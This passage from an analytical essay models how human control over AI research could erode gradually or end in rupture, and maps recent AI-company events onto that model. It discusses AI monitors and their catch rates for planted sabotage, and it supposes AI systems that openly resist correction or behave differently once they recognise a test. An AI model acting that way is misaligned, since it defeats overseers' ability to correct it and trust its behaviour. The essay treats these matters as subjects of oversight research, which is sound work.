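If v is the visible share of the loss, people respond once the total loss exceeds 0.2/v. The correction can succeed only if the loss is no more than 0.5 by then, so v must be greater than 0.4. This condition doesn't depend on the speed of delegation, so if people respond at once, slower erosion only delays the same result.

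The speed at which control is lost matters when a response takes time to organise. If people can see the full loss, they can take five years to act and still succeed, but if they see half of it, they can take only one. If control falls by 0.10 a year instead of 0.05, these limits shrink to two years and zero. In this model, slowing AI development helps only if people act within the extra time or use it to see more of what they are losing.

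A lower response threshold can make up for poor visibility. If people act when the visible loss exceeds 0.1, the run in which 0.3 of the loss is visible gets a response in year 7, when 0.65 of control is left, and the correction succeeds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a rule of this kind, called "pacing", in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. Pacing means deciding beforehand which automated research activities are too risky past a certain level. If companies cross that level, the government would give them reasons to move resources elsewhere, for example into spreading existing AI capabilities. But such a rule still depends on visibility, because it responds only to what somebody measures.

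### When a failed correction becomes a rupture

The run with 0.3 visible ends in rupture only if somebody attempts a correction and somebody else openly resists it. The resistance could come from an AI system, or from a company or ministry that benefits from the new arrangement. If nobody attempts a correction in year 14, control keeps falling and reaches zero in year 20, which is a transfer without rupture. The same happens if a parliament passes a law that no official can carry out and everyone quietly ignores it.

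Whether a party resists depends on what it would gain by doing so. Suppose one party has gained all the control that people lost, and the outcome of resisting depends on odds rather than a fixed cut-off of 0.5. If the party gives way, it keeps half its gains. If it resists, its chance of keeping everything equals the share of control it holds, and otherwise it loses everything. Resisting also lowers its payoff by 0.1, whether it wins or loses.

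| Year | Value of giving way | Value of resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | −0.04 | Gives way |
| 9 | 0.225 | 0.10 | Gives way |
| 14 | 0.35 | 0.39 | Resists |

Late corrections are therefore less likely to succeed and more likely to meet resistance. A better offer could still prevent a rupture. If the party could keep three quarters of its gains in year 14, giving way would be worth about 0.53 to it, so it would settle, as the British Crown did in exchange for income and rank. An early correction can also cause a rupture if the other side overestimates its chances.

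### What the toy leaves out

The toy model has at most one opponent, but a real transition may involve many AI systems with different aims. These systems might restrain each other, leaving people with more control than in the model, or they might fail together. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classifies risks partly by whether they arise from one system or several interacting ones, and by whether small causes can have disproportionate effects. The toy model covers only the simplest combination. Chin also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, whereas in the toy model a gradual loss can lead to a sudden one.

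Delegation may also accelerate. Suppose the yearly loss of control starts at 0.05 and grows by a fifth each year. If half the loss is visible, people respond in year 6 with 0.504 of control left, which is just enough to succeed. A one-year delay would leave them with 0.35, which is too little. In the steady version, the same delay left exactly 0.50.

Some evidence suggests that AI development is accelerating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure the company's progress. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times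 plausible, and readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Faster progress also does not necessarily mean faster loss of control, and Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

Third, the model omits learning. People may get better at spotting losses, or they may forget how to do the work. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which some participants used an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. Those participants then solved 57 per cent of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had the assistant. Another study they cite found that management consultants gained skills if they worked through problems jointly with AI or gave it only selected tasks, but gained none if they handed over the thinking. The amount of control needed for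 a correction could therefore rise or fall over time. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the run with half the loss visible would fail.

### Recent events by mode

Several events from 2025 and 2026 fit the modes of institutional change, though some fit loosely.

| Event | Likely mode | Variable most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development | Possible drift | Speed of delegation |
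| Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy | Displacement | Response threshold |
| AI companies sign a White House accord | Layering | Visibility |
| Illinois passes an AI audit law | Layering | Visibility |
| The research archive arXiv tightens its rules for computer science | Layering, as a correction | Capacity to correct |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Correction | Effective control |

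Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction.

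These figures measure delegation. To show drift, we would also need evidence that the rules for human supervision stayed the same while their effect weakened. There are hints of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces so much code. A monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week for further checks, and about 50 reach a human. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", which is a deliberate choice rather than neglect. Anthropic also uses an automated monitor to check every action by these systems before it takes effect. If the monitoring works, the company may have delegated a great deal while losing little control.

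According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an Anthropic workforce study found that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If they never had to wait, they could in principle work up to five times as fast. The waiting shows that humans still make decisions, but the potential speedup gives the company a strong reason to ask them less often.

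The same study bears on the capacity to correct, because companies that train fewer beginners may later lack experienced people to supervise AI. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* puts the junior share of technical staff at 14 per cent, down from 21 per cent in early 2025. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled, so the falling share does not yet mean fewer people in training.

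In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. This was displacement, because one rule replaced another even though the policy kept its name. Mahoney and Thelen's prediction table also suggests displacement when a rule is fairly precise and outsiders cannot veto changes to it. In the toy model's run with half the loss visible, raising the response threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 would delay the response from year 9 to year 13, when only 0.35 of control is left. Anthropic's defenders could reply that if competition would have forced the company to break its old pledge anyway, dropping it changed little.

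The accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. It adds promises to the companies' existing policies, while Illinois' law adds a legal duty. Both are layering, but unlike the private pensions that European conservatives hoped would displace public ones, these additions could strengthen control. We can't tell from the mode of a change who gains from it. ArXiv's moderators, for example, regained some control through an added rule. After AI made it easy to mass-produce weak papers, the archive began in 2025 to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first.

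The training pauses come closest to the toy model's successful corrections. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after a security incident involving its models. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies could evidently still stop these activities. But the pauses followed incidents that were easy to see, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a loss that caused no incident. They also don't show whether either company could do its research without AI.

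None of these processes has ended, so they cannot show which ending is most likely. The examples come mostly from two companies, often from those companies' own accounts. For example, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude models rated how far AI had automated each kind of task in a sample of about 15,000. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

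In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, but does not conclude that the risk was high.

### Measurements that would separate the models

The main models of how erosion ends predict different patterns beforehand.

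| Model | What should happen before the ending |
|---|---|
| Transfer without rupture | Incidents stay rare, but taking work back gets steadily harder |
| Accumulating fragility | Recovery from each incident takes longer |
| Friction | Unreviewed work piles up, then drops sharply after an incident |
| Self-undermining rules | People keep reviewing while the benefit of skipping reviews grows |
| Shifting power | One side's chance of winning a dispute jumps before anyone can revise the terms |

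A planned refusal would be a more useful test of these models than counting incidents, because a low count fits several of them. A company could choose teams at random to work for a week without AI, and record how much they produced and how long they took to take over unfinished tasks. Repeating this every six months would show whether the capacity to correct was falling. The company would lose a lot of output, and would lose more as it came to depend more on AI, but that loss is part of what the test measures.

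Researchers can measure visibility by planting faults. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. If all of these were harmful and the monitor caught 60 per cent of planted faults, there would have been about 35,000 harmful actions in total, of which 14,000 went through. These estimates are too low if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones. AI models are also increasingly able to recognise tests, and may behave differently during them.

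Chan and colleagues also propose recording the share of AI-produced work that turns out to be defective, separately for each level of human review. If lightly reviewed work stays as good as closely reviewed work while delegation grows, the AI may need less supervision. If the lightly reviewed work gets worse just as the company starts using AI for its most important decisions, the company is probably delegating more than it can control.

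Other indicators are easier to collect but less informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent was working alone for longer. This measures delegation, but not whether users could still take over. Anthropic also reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. As Raj notes in *AI is now building AI*, the company calls this an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power.

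Companies may not want to publish some of these figures, because competitors could learn from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, including how often AI systems try to subvert research and how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. This would raise visibility for officials but not for voters, so it would lead to an earlier response only if officials were willing to act without public pressure.
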